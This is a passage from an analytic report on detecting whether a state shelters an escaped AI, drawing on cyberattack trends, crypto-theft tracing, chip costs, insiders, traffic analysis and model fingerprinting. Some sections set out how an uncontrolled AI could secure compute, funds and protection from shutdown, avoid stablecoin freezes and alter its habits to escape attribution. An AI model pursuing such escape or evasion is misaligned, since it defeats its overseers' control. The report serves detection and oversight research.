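If the trend rises by 2 points a month, for example, a model that scores 14 points above it is seven months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The jump was real, but its size was uncertain even with direct access to test scores.

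Some observers had missed the jump because certain tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had become so easy that good and very good models both scored near the maximum. Harder tests did separate these models. One was ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

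The evidence on finding flaws was closer to what outsiders would have about a state. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a similar search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which had already been heavily checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical improvement in finding flaws was unclear.

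Analysts cannot give a state's hackers standard tests, and the hackers' budget is secret. An analyst who saw a state exploit three times as many new flaws would have to consider whether it had a better AI or had spent more on an ordinary one. The distinction may also matter only briefly. If the trend Epoch AI measured held, other leading models would have caught up with Mythos Preview by about November 2026. A host state with a similar lead would have stood out for several months, and only if it used its new abilities where others could see them.

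### Why this sign is getting weaker

Open-weight models have raised the baseline cyber capability of every state. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at command-line work, and free software such as PentAGI can coordinate a group of AI agents in an attack. A government with a few servers and some competent programmers can sharply improve its hacking without help from an uncontrolled AI.

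Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the AI-agent methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had reached every class of attacker it investigated. The attacks relied on familiar techniques, such as stolen passwords and phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access), but AI did much of the work that had once required a team.

A sudden jump in hacking capability is weaker evidence that a state is sheltering an AI when more other states also show one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of states sheltering an AI would show a large jump within a year. If only 3 percent of other states showed such a jump in 2023, the likelihood ratio was 20 and the sign was fairly strong. If 30 percent of other states do so now, the ratio is 2.

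Comparing a state with similar countries can help show whether a jump in its capability has an unusual cause. If most countries' hackers doubled their output and one country's increased tenfold, widely available tools explain only part of that country's increase. The comparison works best for a state with a small cyber program and no obvious way to improve it, though even such a state could have hired a foreign contractor. It works worst for China, Russia and the United States, which already have large programs and could absorb an AI's help without much visible change.

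The absence of a jump is only weak evidence against sheltering. The state might use the AI for research, or keep its attacks at their old level to avoid attention.

### Signs that an AI is acting for itself

Evidence that an AI carried out an attack does not show that the AI was uncontrolled. Investigators would learn more from what the attacker wanted. An AI acting for itself would need computing power, money, backup copies and protection from shutdown. A state's hackers usually try to steal secrets, gain influence or commit sabotage, although North Korea's also steal cryptocurrency. A long series of break-ins in which the attacker took AI chips or cloud accounts but left valuable secrets would therefore be unusual for a state.

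However, criminals produce the same pattern. ShinyHunters affiliates stole access keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks at the victims' expense. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. Both groups appear to have been motivated by profit.

A host state that supplied the AI with chips and electricity would also make this clue fainter, because the AI would have less reason to steal them. Outsiders might then see an attacker that had been stealing computing resources go quiet around the time a state's hacking improved. The timing could easily be a coincidence, but it would be worth investigating, particularly if the state's methods resembled the earlier attacker's.

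Another clue is attacks that conflict with the host's interests. Governments usually limit the damage they do because they fear retaliation, and an AI with poor judgment or different goals might not. Attacks that harmed the host's allies, or continued after its leaders had clearly tried to stop them, would suggest that the government did not fully control them. But governments lose control of people and ordinary software too. Members of APT41, a Chinese contractor group, attacked video game companies for personal profit, and the Stuxnet worm spread well beyond the Iranian nuclear facilities it was built to damage.

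Pauses in an operation could also indicate whether a human is supervising it. The 2025 campaign paused for human approval before certain steps, such as exploiting a flaw. An attack that continued for weeks, with changing methods and new targets but no such pauses, would be less likely to have a human supervisor. However, victims would rarely see enough of the attack to be sure, and a state could also let a controlled AI act alone.

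Investigators can learn more about an intruder by setting up a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable computer that records how the intruder behaves. In one early experiment, AI attackers spent about 90 percent of their commands on decoys. Honeypots may help distinguish an AI from a person, but they cannot show who, if anyone, gives the AI its orders.

The habits visible in a state's cyberattacks could be more useful as evidence after a known escape. The developer would have records of how its system chose tools, recovered from errors and left notes for other copies. If the state's attacks later showed the same unusual combination of habits, the system or a copy of it could plausibly be responsible. Nobody has yet shown that such habits reliably identify a particular AI, and a capable one might change them. A match also wouldn't show whether the state was sheltering the system or had stolen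 a copy that it fully controlled.

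## Unusual financial flows

A host state has to pay for chips, electricity and any rented computing, and the AI may bring in money by working, trading or stealing. Payments in either direction leave records that last for years. Investigators who learn the name of a front company or the address of a digital wallet can therefore examine payments made before anyone was suspicious.

### Which payments leave records

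| Record | What it shows | Who can see it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Payer, recipient, amount and date | The banks involved, and authorities that receive a report or demand the data | A front company can hide the real payer |
| Cloud billing | Account holder, payment method, chips rented and hours used | The cloud provider | A reseller may hold the customer's details |
| Company registers | Directors, addresses, founding dates and sometimes owners | Anyone, in many countries | Stand-in directors and secret owners |
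| Public blockchains | Every transfer between addresses | Anyone | Addresses have no names attached |

A host state would pay its own utility in local currency through its own banks, so foreign observers would probably never see those payments. Payments for chips are more visible because chips usually come from abroad and suppliers often want dollars. Most dollar transfers between foreign banks pass through a bank in the United States, which gives US authorities some view of deals with no other US connection.

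An AI would have trouble opening a bank account, since banks ask for an identified person or company. It could hold cryptocurrency more easily, because a blockchain address needs only a private key, a long secret number that software can generate almost instantly. But the AI would still need ordinary money to buy from sellers who accept nothing else. A government could solve this problem by providing identities, front companies and a cooperative bank.

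An AI without a host would have to keep paying for its own computing. If payments from its known wallets stopped while it was still active and the wallets still held money, somebody else might have started paying. The AI might instead have stolen access to a cloud account or opened wallets that nobody had found.

### How investigators linked the Bybit theft to North Korea

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea and listed 51 addresses that held or had held the stolen money. The FBI did not explain how it reached this conclusion, but private tracing firms work openly and use a well-known method.

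A blockchain is a public ledger that records the sending and receiving addresses, amount and time of each transfer. The victim of a theft knows which transfers were unauthorized, so investigators start with the addresses that received them and follow the money from there. Thieves split it among many addresses, swap one currency for another, and use services called bridges to move it between blockchains. Money is harder to follow through mixers, which pool many people's funds before paying them out again.

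Investigators then look for links to addresses they have already tied to earlier crimes. According to Arete's *Suspected North Korean Actors Pull off the Largest Crypto Heist in History*, the tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis found that wallets in the Bybit theft overlapped with known North Korean wallets.

Some overlaps are much stronger evidence than others. Anyone can send money to a known North Korean address, perhaps to mislead investigators, but only someone with the private key can send money from it. Two thieves may also use the same launderer. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says that TraderTraitor, the North Korean group blamed for the Bybit theft, quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese criminal networks for a lump sum or a percentage. People who think they are watching North Korea move the money are often watching those launderers, he told Greig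 (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. An overlap late in the trail may therefore identify the launderer rather than the thief.

Blockchain data alone cannot connect any of these wallets to a government. Investigators make that connection using other evidence about the earlier thefts, such as malware, servers, seized accounts and secret intelligence. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* places TraderTraitor in the Third Bureau of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Each new attribution relies partly on older ones, so a mistake in an early case could carry over into later ones. This risk is small in North Korea's case because investigators have about a decade of thefts to compare, but they would have none for a new host state.

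Tracing the Bybit money did little to recover it. In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 percent had been frozen and that about 28 percent could no longer be traced.

### The Binance theft and the hijacked AI tool

The largest known cryptocurrency theft came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange. TRM Labs blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor the same day with "high confidence", according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The FBI agreed two days later. North Korea denies responsibility.

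White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, had called North Korea "very likely" within hours, before the tracing firms had published anything. White was judging from the base rate, since North Korean hackers have been accused of nearly every cryptocurrency theft of this size. Later evidence supported this judgment. The tracing firm Elliptic linked one of the wallets that received Binance's money to a theft earlier in 2026 from another exchange, Bitget. White adds that North Korean hackers have recognizable ways of funding their wallets, making test transfers and laundering the proceeds.

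The hackers had spent about five months getting in. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a programming tool they had tampered with. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September a second engineer interviewed several times for a job at a fake company, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they ran a script that began moving the money.

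Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought that no AI agent was running the laundering and that people were probably supervising ordinary automation, Greig reports. A Chainalysis investigator likewise said the hackers had prepared the procedures in advance, so each stage began as soon as money reached a wallet. Parts of the case could still look like the work of an autonomous AI. An AI tool was involved, and most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Elliptic counted about 40,000 laundering transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with the funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

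The AI tool belonged to the victim, so its use reveals little about what AI the thieves themselves had, though the Kimsuky logs showed that North Korean hackers do run AI models on their own servers. Fake job interviews are an old North Korean technique, and the country was accused of stealing $620 million from the game Axie Infinity in 2022, when no AI could have planned such an operation. A known group with a long record is enough to explain the Binance theft without a sheltered AI.

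Blockchain tracing can suggest which state received the money, but it cannot show who or what planned the theft. If an uncontrolled AI had planned it for North Korea, the state could have given the AI the same fake companies, wallets and launderers. Investigators would then have found the same overlaps and blamed the same group.

The size of the theft also doesn't help show whether a state is sheltering an uncontrolled AI system. Chainalysis put North Korea's thefts in 2025 at a record $2 billion, so the Binance theft alone brought in more than three times as much as the previous best year. Such a jump would be striking in most kinds of state revenue, but in cryptocurrency theft a single successful break-in can account for all of it.

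### How much of the Binance money was stopped

Investigators stopped far more of the money than they had after Bybit. By November 23, the United States had helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about 46 percent of the total. The department also asked a court to let it take ownership of more than $1.1 billion, the usual step before a judge decides who should get the money. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) notes that this sum was already frozen, so it does not add to the $2.9 billion, and that the government has not said how much Binance has got back.

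Most of the frozen money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies Tether and Circle issue the two largest and can block any address from spending them. They can also destroy the blocked coins and issue new ones to the victim. White estimates that about $2.4 billion was in these two currencies. The thieves converted much of the rest into Ethereum's currency, ether, which no company can block in this way.

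An AI that relied on stolen stablecoins could lose its funds within minutes of someone identifying its wallets, because issuers can freeze the coins. It would be safer with ether or bitcoin, or with a government that let it exchange its money within the country's borders. The risk of a freeze is one reason an AI might seek a host state and move money there soon after a theft.

### Tracing a weapons network through its accounts

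Financial records have also helped expose how sanctioned states buy and sell weapons. One well-documented network came to light in July 2016, when authorities intercepted an air shipment from China to Eritrea containing 45 boxes of Glocom-brand military radios and accessories.

Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian company and advertised battlefield radios on its website. In 2017, the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, which investigated sanctions violations for the Security Council, reported that Glocom was a front for the North Korean company Pan Systems Pyongyang. The panel found two registered Malaysian companies behind the brand and traced their directors and shareholders to North Koreans. Pan Systems used bank accounts, front companies and agents, mostly in China and Malaysia, to buy electronic parts and sell finished radios. The panel concluded that the Reconnaissance General Bureau,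 the service that TraderTraitor belongs to, ran the business.

The financial records were most useful after the shipment had given investigators a name. Until then, the bank transfers presumably looked like those of any small electronics company. Payments by a front company that buys servers would likely also mean little until a customs seizure, an informant or a suspicious supplier drew attention to it. Investigators could then use the payments to identify the other companies in the network and estimate how much hardware it had bought.

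The UN panel no longer exists, because Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. White quotes a 2025 report by the team, which found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly to trade in military equipment and in raw materials such as copper. When a seller accepts stablecoins, the buyer doesn't need a bank, so no bank reports the payment. But the payment stays on a public ledger, and anyone who later identifies the seller's address can see everything else it received.

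### Would the spending stand out?

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are a useful comparison because outsiders can estimate them unusually well. Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion of losses between 2021 and 2026 to suspected North Korean hackers. Excluding the theft from Binance, the losses average about $1.1 billion a year. The Binance theft came to about $6.34 billion, of which investigators stopped $2.9 billion. That leaves roughly $3.4 billion, minus the launderers' share.

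The Super Micro and Megaspeed smuggling cases imply prices of about $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The table uses the higher price, and its electricity costs are based on 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

| H100-equivalents | Purchase cost | Electricity per year | Purchase as share of an average year's thefts, without Binance | Purchase as share of the Binance money not stopped |
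|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $0.6 million | $36,000 | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | $18 million | $1.1 million | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | $180 million | $11 million | 16% | 5% |
| 100,000 | $1.8 billion | $114 million | 160% | 52% |

The cost of a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 1,000 agents, would be too small to notice in these totals. TRM Labs put the Binance theft at $6.36 billion and Bureaucracy Times puts it at $6.34 billion, a difference of $20 million that would pay for the whole cluster. North Korea could afford even 10,000 H100-equivalents if a smuggler charged double, but it would have difficulty finding someone to sell it the chips. Only the largest cluster would compete seriously with the country's other uses for the money, such as its ballistic missile program. US officials said in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of that program.

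Richer governments could pay for a smaller cluster from an ordinary defense or research budget, so the spending is much more likely to stand out in the buyer's accounts than in national totals. If a new trading company with no previous sales pays $18 million for servers, its bank is well placed to notice, and so is the supplier if it asks where the money came from.

### Checks on buyers and cloud customers

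Under "know your customer" and anti-money-laundering rules, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Governments have already extended part of this system to hardware. In November 2023, the US Treasury and Commerce Departments asked banks to put a special code on reports of suspected export-control evasion so that officials could find them. Warning signs include a new company buying controlled goods and a payment from a third country with no evident connection to the deal.

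Cloud companies face looser rules. US sanctions law forbids American companies to serve listed people and organizations, so the large providers check customers' names against the lists. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become binding. The November 2026 export rule gives providers a new reason to learn who their customers are, but it covers only large-scale use by companies from embargoed countries such as China.

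In 2023, AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a broader scheme in which providers would verify anyone who rented more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report the riskiest cases to the government. They designed it for the training of the most advanced models, and it would be much harder to catch a sheltered AI that only needed to run. At Hyperstack's prices, enough chips for one copy of Kimi K3 cost about $47,000 a month, an ordinary bill for a small software company. A threshold low enough to include such a customer would also include many start-ups and university laboratories. If the threshold were higher, a customer could stay below it by dividing the work among several providers.

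The main objection is cost. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. A 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, their trade group, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of only 4 percent of their reports. Banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and a report can be useful years later even if no one contacts the bank about it. Still, cloud companies would probably file many unhelpful reports too, because they would be looking for something that is not known to have ever happened.

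Privacy is the other common objection. Billing records can reveal when a company is developing a product or how much a laboratory is spending, and customers may not want a foreign government to have them. Some would move to providers in countries without such rules, leaving investigators with less information than before. To reduce the problem, providers could keep the records themselves until an official had a specific reason to ask for them. Providers already collect much of the information for billing, so most of the extra expense would come from verifying it.

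Identity verification is also becoming less reliable. On November 12, 2026, the FBI blamed North Korea for a separate scheme, FaceStealer, that took $400 million over 18 months by hijacking messaging apps and recording deepfake videos, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). A service that can do this could probably pass many video identity checks, and it could also pay a real person to open the account.

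### Sanctions evasion, corruption and ordinary crime

Sanctions evasion produces the most similar financial flows. A state that cannot use ordinary banks will pay for almost everything through front companies, from machine tools to luxury cars, whether or not it shelters an AI. The method of payment is therefore almost no evidence of sheltering. The purchases themselves are more informative, though a sanctioned state may want AI chips for its own program.

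Corruption can resemble secret spending on hardware. An official might announce a computing center, pay a relative's company three times the market price and keep the difference. Analysts who saw only the payments could think the state had bought three times as many chips as it had. Shipping records and pictures of the building would help them tell the two apart, because a corrupt contract often produces less hardware than the money should have bought, while a secret cluster has more hardware than the published budget could buy.

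Criminals also steal cryptocurrency and spend some of it on computing. A gang might rent chips to write malware, mine more cryptocurrency or resell access to AI models. Some governments tolerate such gangs or take a share of their income, so stolen money that reaches officials is not good evidence of an uncontrolled AI either.

If an AI system created a cryptocurrency wallet before it escaped, its developer's logs might contain the address. If that wallet later paid a company that was importing servers for a government, the payment would connect the system to the government's purchases more directly than any pattern of laundering, because only the holder of the private key can spend from a wallet. However, the host state's intelligence service might have taken the key and be spending the money itself.

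## Insiders, foreign specialists and network traffic

Chips, buildings and payments can reveal that a state is running a large computing project, but not which AI model the project uses or whether the government controls that model. The people who run the machines may know both. Messages leaving the site may also contain text the AI wrote, which investigators could compare with the output of a model known to have escaped.

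### What each kind of insider would know

Senior officials would know most about the government's arrangement with the AI. An intelligence chief might know where the AI came from, what the government had promised it, and what happened the last time the government refused one of its requests. But very few officials would know this much, and they would depend on engineers, or on the AI's own account, to know what the system was doing.

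Engineers would see how the system behaved and could report whether staff could stop a task, whether anyone had tried to retrain the model, and what happened when its plans conflicted with an order. They might not know where it came from, because their managers could tell them it was a domestic model or one that spies had stolen.

Suppliers would know what they delivered, where it went and how much cooling the buyer wanted. They are the easiest insiders to reach, since many live outside the host state, but they would usually know nothing about the software.

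Defectors can speak freely, but their knowledge ends when they leave. *How North Korea Revolutionized the Internet as a Tool for Rogue Regimes*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future, summarizes the account of a defector who had worked with dozens of other North Korean hackers in a house in China. Each man had to earn nearly $100,000 a year, 80 percent of which went to the regime. Someone at that level can describe the quotas and daily work in detail but may not know who planned the operation.

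Whistleblowers are still in their jobs, so they can supply current documents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes formal programs with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular face-to-face contact between staff and inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective. But both papers are about checking compliance with an agreement, and a host state would probably not let foreign inspectors meet its engineers. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward at a foreign cloud company, a chip distributor or the AI's original developer.

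### How many people would have to keep the secret

Developing a leading model takes hundreds of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice something, such as data-center maintenance staff.

Running a finished model takes far fewer people than developing one. A state running one copy on a few servers might need only 10 to 20 people who knew what the system was, including the officials who approved it. This is a guess, since there are no known cases. A building for 10,000 chips would involve hundreds of construction workers and technicians, but most could believe they were working on an ordinary data center.

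The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it to outsiders in a given year, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent a year. With 287 people, it is 76 percent. But if careful vetting and surveillance cut each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance of a leak among 287 people falls to 13 percent.

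*Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a violator could rely on a small, closely watched group, and that AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs. A sheltered AI could write its own software and diagnose its own faults, so it might need people mainly for physical work. But concealment can require more people. The paper's example is an underwater data center, which might require help from one of the few companies that have built one.

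### Curveball and the problem of false sources

An analyst who receives a report from an insider has to ask whether the person could have known the information, whether their earlier reports proved right, and what they want. Many Western agencies grade the source and the information separately, with a letter from A to F for reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. The two grades can differ because an honest source may repeat a false rumor and a habitual liar may occasionally tell the truth.

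The best-known failure of this process involved Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories and that he had worked on them. Germany passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 relied heavily on his story, as did Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up.

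His detailed technical account was persuasive, but American intelligence officers could not question him themselves before the war. Powell also cited other sources, so the claim seemed to have independent support. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled one of those sources a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people who wrote the estimate and the speech.

Satellite pictures also contradicted al-Janabi's story, showing a wall across the route he said the trucks took through one site. Some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. At Al Kibar, analysts trusted the photographs from inside the reactor because they matched satellite images. If analysts treat a mismatch as deception by the state and a match as confirmation, checking a source's account against satellite images cannot count against the source.

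A source inside an AI facility could offer a stronger check than most. The developer of an unreleased model could calculate a hash of its weights, a short code that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. If an engineer in the suspected host state supplied the same hash, the engineer or a contact would almost certainly have had access to a copy. A different hash would prove much less, because further training would change it. A matching hash would not show who was in charge of the copy, so investigators would still have to rely on the engineer's word for that.

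### Foreign recruits and silent researchers

Changes in where specialists work can suggest a secret project even if none of them reveals it. North Korean visitors gave US agencies their first lead on Syria's reactor. A host state might recruit foreign engineers who know how to run large models across many chips. Job advertisements, conference lists, visas and professional networking sites can reveal such hiring. But governments and companies everywhere want the same engineers for ordinary AI projects, so recruitment is weak evidence of sheltering unless the country has no visible project that needs them. The AI could also provide much of the technical advice itself, in which case the state might not recruit any foreigners.

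Researchers who stop publishing are another possible sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he correctly told Stalin in a letter that this pointed to a secret bomb project. But fission was a small field in which scientists had published almost everything until shortly before. AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, and a researcher who joins one may publish nothing for years. Silence would be more informative if a whole university group stopped publishing at the same time and its members did not appear at any known company.

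### What open sources reveal about North Korea and Russia

North Korea is one of the world's most closed countries, yet its AI institutions are partly visible. The Moscow Times, citing the specialist outlet NK News, reports an interview with Kim Kwang Hyok, director of the AI Institute at Kim Il Sung University. He said the institute was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, though sanctions were a significant obstacle. He also described a translation program for seven languages and a planned system for a hospital in Pyongyang. Lenta.ru's *В КНДР появился собственный искусственный интеллект* (November 20, 2026) reported that North Korean television had shown a domestic chatbot called "Source of Wisdom", which translates text and answers scientific questions.

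North Korea's ties with Russia grew noticeably in the autumn of 2026. In late September the two countries agreed to recognize each other's university degrees (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea, Russia ink deal to recognize university degrees*). Three weeks later their education chiefs agreed to expand exchanges in AI, and other delegations discussed information technology and law enforcement (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). In November, *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) revealed a pact between Russia's Federal Security Service and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau that covers Russia's highest level of state secrecy.

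The two countries have been drawing closer since 2022, and military cooperation over the war in Ukraine is a sufficient reason for a secrecy agreement. They would probably have signed all three agreements whether or not either was sheltering an AI. Russia would also be a poor source of hardware for a joint AI project, because it relies heavily on imports for advanced chips, according to a former South Korean diplomat quoted by The Moscow Times. An analyst who already suspected such a project could still easily read these events as preparation for it.

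A closer link between a security service and AI research would be more relevant. In March 2025, Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with contacts inside North Korea, cited one anonymous source in reporting that Kim Jong Un had ordered the creation of Research Center 227, a hacking research unit under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Odessa Journal's *North Korea has strengthened its intelligence operations* later gave the center an initial staff of 90 and said it would use AI, but it took both details from another website, so it may not independently confirm the first report. If the center exists, it is most likely a state hacking unit that uses AI under human direction.

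### What North Korea's internet traffic showed

North Korea should be one of the easiest countries for studying the volume, timing and destinations of network traffic, because so few people there have access to the global internet. Its main block has only 1,024 IP addresses, and two of them handled about 30 percent of the country's traffic in the three years to 2019.

Recorded Future found that traffic to and from North Korean networks had grown by nearly 300 percent since 2017, and that peak use had moved from weekends and evenings to weekday working hours. The company suggested that the country's leaders had begun to use the internet for work. Other causes of the growth included new mail and file servers and a new connection through the Russian company TransTelekom, which carried 45 percent of the traffic by 2019. A rise this large therefore did not mean that North Korea had built a large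 computing center.

The study's attempt to measure cryptocurrency mining is closer to the problem of finding a hidden AI. Recorded Future saw mining of the currency Monero increase at least tenfold, but all the activity passed through one address with an unknown number of machines behind it. The company could not tell how much computing power the miners had or which North Korean organization ran them. A UN panel had heard that a branch of the military was mining, but the traffic was not enough to confirm that this was the same operation.

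Links to servers abroad were also somewhat informative. Recorded Future identified eight countries where North Koreans were probably living, including China, India and Kenya, by looking for unusually heavy traffic together with visits to local news and government sites. But it found the method less useful each year because more traffic was encrypted and more of it ended at large cloud companies. Observers often could not tell from a connection to a rented server what the server was doing.

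The latest study found for this report, *Despite Sanctions, North Koreans Continue to Use Foreign Technology* (Recorded Future, 2024), used data from January 2023 to March 2024, when almost no foreigners were in the country. In June 2023, activity was high until about 1 a.m., dropped at 2 a.m. and rose again at 9 a.m. Recorded Future could not determine why people were online so late, though they may have been working for clients in other time zones. It also saw 31 North Korean addresses connect to 35 services that hide a user's destination. The company had only a small sample of traffic from one address range, and *North Koreans use VPNs, love Apple and stay up late* (NK News, 2024) notes that some people questioned the company's methods.

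Publishing such findings can make the next study harder. The first report appeared in July 2017. By early 2018, North Korean users had largely abandoned Western social media and were hiding much more of their traffic, according to Recorded Future's *North Korea’s Ruling Elite Adapt Internet Behavior to Foreign Scrutiny*. The hidden or encrypted share of traffic then fell from 13 percent to just above 5 percent by late 2018, but rose to 9.5 percent in 2019.

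A sheltered AI might be most visible when it arrives. In April 2019, attackers flooded a North Korean address with 1.5 gigabits of data a second, several orders of magnitude above normal traffic. Recorded Future noticed the attack even though it lasted less than an hour. Copying Kimi K3's weights into the country at that speed would take about 2.3 hours. A courier could avoid creating this traffic by carrying the weights on a few disks, and in a country with a large internet industry nobody would notice a transfer of this size.

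Once the model was running, its text would use very little network capacity. A thousand agents producing 11 tokens a second each would generate roughly 0.4 megabits a second, less than a tenth of a typical high-definition video stream. Transferring stolen files or scanning foreign networks would add much more, but ordinary state hackers produce similar traffic.

### Recognizing a model from its writing

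If investigators obtained text from a suspected AI, they could try to identify the model from patterns in the text. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program on about 10,000 responses from each of five chatbots in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). The program then identified the source of new responses 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Its accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model had rephrased or translated the text.

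A more recent study found less encouraging results for altered text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 prompts to eight models from different families, measured features such as word choice, grammar, punctuation and meaning, and trained a simple statistical program to match responses to models. Accuracy may have been lower partly because the program had less training text and more models to choose from.

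The table shows the paper's results with all features combined. The likelihood ratios are calculated by assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other seven models.

| Text | Accuracy (guessing gives 12.5%) | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81% | 30 |
| Fully paraphrased by an AI model | 72% | 18 |
| Openings, endings, formatting and punctuation removed | 67% | 14 |
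| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% | 9 |

A ratio of 9 is still useful evidence, but these tests were easier than a real investigation, mainly because the program had to choose from a list of eight models. It would have picked one of the eight even if another model had written the text. Investigators looking for an escaped AI would need sample text from that AI, which its developer could provide, and from every other model the state could plausibly be using.

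Related models are also harder to tell apart. When Modarres and colleagues tried to distinguish between pairs of Llama models, accuracy was only 61 to 72 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. Sun and colleagues got 59.8 percent among four sizes of one model, against 25 percent for guessing. An unreleased model would probably write much like its developer's public models, which a state's hackers might be using through ordinary accounts. Further training can cause the opposite problem by making a model's writing increasingly different from the original's.

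Identification also depends on the kind of text. In a test on prompts from a new source, Modarres and colleagues identified 95 percent of responses that argued a case or gave advice but only 36 percent of those that rewrote existing text. The text that investigators are most likely to intercept, such as phishing messages in a fixed format or summaries of stolen documents, is more like rewritten text than argument or advice.

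Asking the model questions avoids some of these problems. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a method that chooses each new question based on the model's earlier answers. The method was designed for online services that anyone can query, and a host state would have little reason to offer such a service.

### Does AI make human sources more valuable?

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. Thomas Mulligan is a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, and his article appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He gives three largely independent reasons:

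- AI makes satellite imagery and other technical collection cheaper for everyone, so an advantage will increasingly come from secrets that only people can provide.
- AI can flood electronic channels with false information. If a state generates ten fake phone calls for every real one, an insider may be able to say which are real.
- Electronic messages will become easier to fake or intercept, so agents and officers will need older methods such as dead drops, in which one person leaves material for another to collect.

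The first reason fits a sheltered AI well, since satellite pictures won't show whether the government can switch it off. Mulligan mentions that people would keep information about off-switches out of computer systems so that the AI could not learn about them. He also expects some AI specialists to care more about the danger of the technology than about rivalry between countries. An engineer who was loyal to the host state but afraid of the AI might therefore talk.

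The second reason is less convincing here because, as Mulligan acknowledges, AI also helps people invent sources. Fabricators can use a model to keep a long story consistent and to make supporting photographs and documents, which previously required an intelligence agency's help. A modern Curveball could supply fake pictures of the laboratories. A host state could also have its AI create many false insiders to make a genuine one harder to identify.

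He suggests that AI could help screen volunteers, and cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. He expects lower accuracy in the field, but even 98 percent would not be enough on its own. If 10 of 1,000 volunteers were genuine, the system would pass about 10 genuine sources and 20 false ones. It would also pass anyone who was sincerely mistaken.

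Officers would then have to test the remaining sources over months or years, preferably in person. But Mulligan also explains that AI makes these meetings more dangerous by searching camera footage for patterns and recognizing the people an officer passes in the street. A state sheltering a capable AI would be unusually well equipped to do this. Human sources could therefore become both more valuable and harder to obtain, which he accepts is compatible with his argument.

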